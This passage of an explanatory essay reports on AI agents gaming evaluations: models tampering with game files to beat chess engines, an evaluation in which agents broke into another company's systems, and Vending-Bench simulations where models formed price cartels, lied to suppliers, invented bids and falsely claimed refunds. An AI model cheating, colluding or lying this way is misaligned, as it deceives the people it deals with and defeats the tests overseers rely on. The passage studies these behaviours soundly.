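| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% |

All nine agents had the same goal and could reach the same files, so access alone cannot explain why some always cheated and others never did. The cheating rates also depended on the agent software. Each model ran inside its own company's software, and when the researchers moved GPT-6 Astra to a general-purpose alternative, its cheating rate rose from 25 to 58 percent.

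Phan and colleagues count using an engine as cheating, although the instructions never forbid it and encourage the agent to look around the files. They argue that a tournament meant to evaluate chess ability implies a ban, just as a job interviewer doesn't have to list every forbidden kind of help. When they added "Don't cheat!" to the chess instructions, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 never cheated, which fits the idea that they had treated the engine as permitted. Gemini 3.8 Flash still cheated in 87 percent of games, which a misunderstanding can hardly explain.

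### The price of playing honestly

Gerson and Aditya adapted Palisade's setup to measure how cheating changes with the number of points an agent must give up for an honest alternative. Besides chess, they used noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board, where four in a row wins. The agent first lost a practice game against a perfect opponent. In the official game, it gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 point for a draw or a loss. It could also give up *c* points for a hint showing the best next move.

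Winning with one hint therefore scores 10 − *c*, where *c* is the deduction for the hint, and winning by cheating scores 10. An agent that considered only its score would cheat whenever the deduction was above zero. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro instead mostly took hints when the deduction was small, and cheated more as it grew. With a deduction of 11 points, winning with a hint scores −1, the same as losing, and the agents almost never took one.

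The three models therefore behaved as if they had an aversion to cheating that a high enough hint price could outweigh. The evidence is preliminary, with 20 games at each price. The measure also leaves out games in which the agent neither bought a hint nor cheated, so it cannot show how often the agents accepted a loss.

Models also tend to cheat more in harder games. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, added files to simple text games and planted ways to cheat in them, such as a hidden answer or an error in the game's code. When they made a puzzle harder, for example by allowing fewer guesses at a word, most models cheated more often. Forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. Telling models that they would be replaced if they lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under that kind of pressure.

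They then tested 12 models on 21 games, in runs of three consecutive games. On average, the models cheated in 17 percent of runs. They exploited a coding error in 35 percent of the runs that offered one, but tried to rewrite an opponent's instructions in only 4 percent. In a separate test with ten word games in a row, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

### Separating computer access from general knowledge

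These agents differ from AlphaZero in two ways. They can change files, whereas AlphaZero could output only legal moves, and they have learned from text what files are and how programs use them. Comparing them with AlphaZero therefore can't show that computer access causes the cheating. A fair test would vary the access and the knowledge separately.

| | Legal moves only | Legal moves and computer access |
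|---|---|---|
| Game engine | AlphaZero | Apparently untested |
| Language model | A model that can only submit moves | The agents that Palisade, Valentine and Phan tested |

Epoch AI, a research organization, runs a chess puzzle test that is close to the lower left cell, because the model can act only by submitting its move through a tool.

Roth and colleagues' notation makes the difference between the columns exact. They write the full list of actions as

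*A* = *A*(game) ∪ *A*(files)

where ∪ means that the agent may choose from either list. For AlphaZero, *A*(files) is empty. Neither program in the left column can tamper with a file, however much it has learned, so both tampering rates there are zero by definition. The informative comparison is between the two programs in the right column.

If the engine with computer access tampered as often as the language model, tampering would not require general knowledge. If it never tampered, access would be dangerous only when combined with that knowledge. The experimenters would also have to make the games equally difficult for both programs, because an engine that wins easily has nothing to gain by cheating. They could give each program positions chosen so that both win equally often without cheating.

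They would have to train the engine with the file commands available, since a network that has never used a command has no basis for choosing it. The result could then depend on how many commands cheating takes. If the engine had 100 file commands and needed to use five of them in the right order, choosing at random would succeed once in 100⁵, or 10 billion, attempts. AlphaZero played 44 million training games at chess, so with one attempt per game it would almost certainly never find the trick. If two commands were enough, it would find the trick about 4,400 times, and reinforcement learning would make those commands more likely, just as it led the boat in CoastRunners to its lagoon. A language model could work out either version in its first game, because its training text includes a great deal about computers.

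On four non-game tasks, Phan and colleagues gave two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same files as newer agents. The older models found fewer of the planted clues, and cheated less often even when they had found one. This is some indirect evidence that ability matters when access stays the same, though companies also trained the models differently. Ability cannot be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model, never cheated at chess or Go.

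Unlike these games, some tests have affected people outside the test computer. In 2026, OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards during an evaluation compromised research infrastructure and then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Phan and colleagues report that gaming the reward contributed to the incident. OpenAI later built a test of whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. But GPT-6 Astra cheated in a quarter of the board games, so a perfect result on one such test does not reliably predict how an agent will behave on another.

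### Shops with real stock and real money

Running a shop takes longer than a game of chess, and the agent has to deal with people. In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, which tests AI agents, had the language model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. They told it to make a profit by stocking popular products, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent chose the stock, talked to customers in the office chat and changed prices directly on the checkout system. People filled the shelves, and the agent had to go through a person to buy anything.

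The agent lost money, mostly by being too generous. It offered a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. That discount turns a 40-cent profit into a 20-cent loss on an item that costs $2 and normally sells for $2.40. The largest drop in the shop's value came when the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and priced them below cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also spent part of two days claiming to be a person, and said it would wear a blue blazer to deliver products.

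The second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), used Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, with better tools. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic attributes much of this to a rule requiring the agent to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. But employees had also grown tired of pestering it for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement.

Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds tripled. The chief executive turned down more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. It was a poor safeguard because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

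Human employees were more useful. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the law. The shopkeeper also offered somebody $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, to watch for thieves, and dropped the idea when an employee objected. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal talked a similar machine in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

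Andon Labs then opened a full-sized shop in San Francisco, Andon Market. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that a Claude-based agent received $100,000, a company card and two human employees to manage. Rent is $7,500 a month on a three-year lease, so the $100,000 would cover about 13 months if spent on nothing else. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026) reports that the agent ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff toilet and put them on sale, and that its mistakes in the staff rota closed the shop for several days. By September, Slashdot was relaying an SFGate report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

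These agents dealt directly with real customers and did little harm to anyone but their owners. They also did not pursue profit very hard. Telling a general system to pursue a narrow goal does not make it a narrow optimizer. AlphaZero's training rewarded only winning, but the shopkeeper was a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful, and its profit goal was a few lines of instructions. Anthropic suspects that the training in helpfulness made the model act as if it wanted to be nice.

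### Simulated shops, price-fixing and lies

In simulations of the same business, newer models have pursued profit much harder. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent ran a vending machine. Each step was easy, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to take advantage of the agent. In a variant called the Arena, several agents compete, each running one machine.

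According to Futurism, Gemini 3 Pro turned $500 into an average of just under $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 turned the same amount into just over $8,000. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182, but it was competing with other agents, so its result isn't strictly comparable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it invented bids from suppliers during the test.

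*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that three earlier Claude models, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Of these behaviors, Opus 4.8 showed only price fixing, and less often, but it also performed worse. The next model, Claude Fable 5, reversed the improvement. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted less. It was also the only one of three competing models to start price collusion in the Arena, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

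Models from other companies have colluded too. When GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, it proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). These agents made explicit agreements in emails that would be evidence of an illegal cartel in a real market, unlike the pricing programs in Calvano's experiment, which reached high prices without communicating.

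Models may not need to deceive to score highly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds (Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026)). Altman has an interest in the comparison, but he was citing Andon Labs' results.

People disagree about what the lying means, because the simulation instructs agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximize their bank balance. In an online discussion, one participant argued that an honest model may still bluff in a game such as Diplomacy, where deceit is part of the game, as long as it can tell games from reality. Others replied that an honest model should not lie to suppliers at all, and that a model with its own ethical standards should keep to them even under such an instruction. In the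 chess experiment, one sentence cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating from 90 to 15 percent, so Andon Labs could make progress on the question by running the same models with the milder instruction from the office shop and counting the lies again.

Until somebody does, the simulations are weak evidence of how the same models would treat real customers. The real shops don't settle the question either, because they used earlier models and the office shopkeeper had no rival AI shop to fix prices with.
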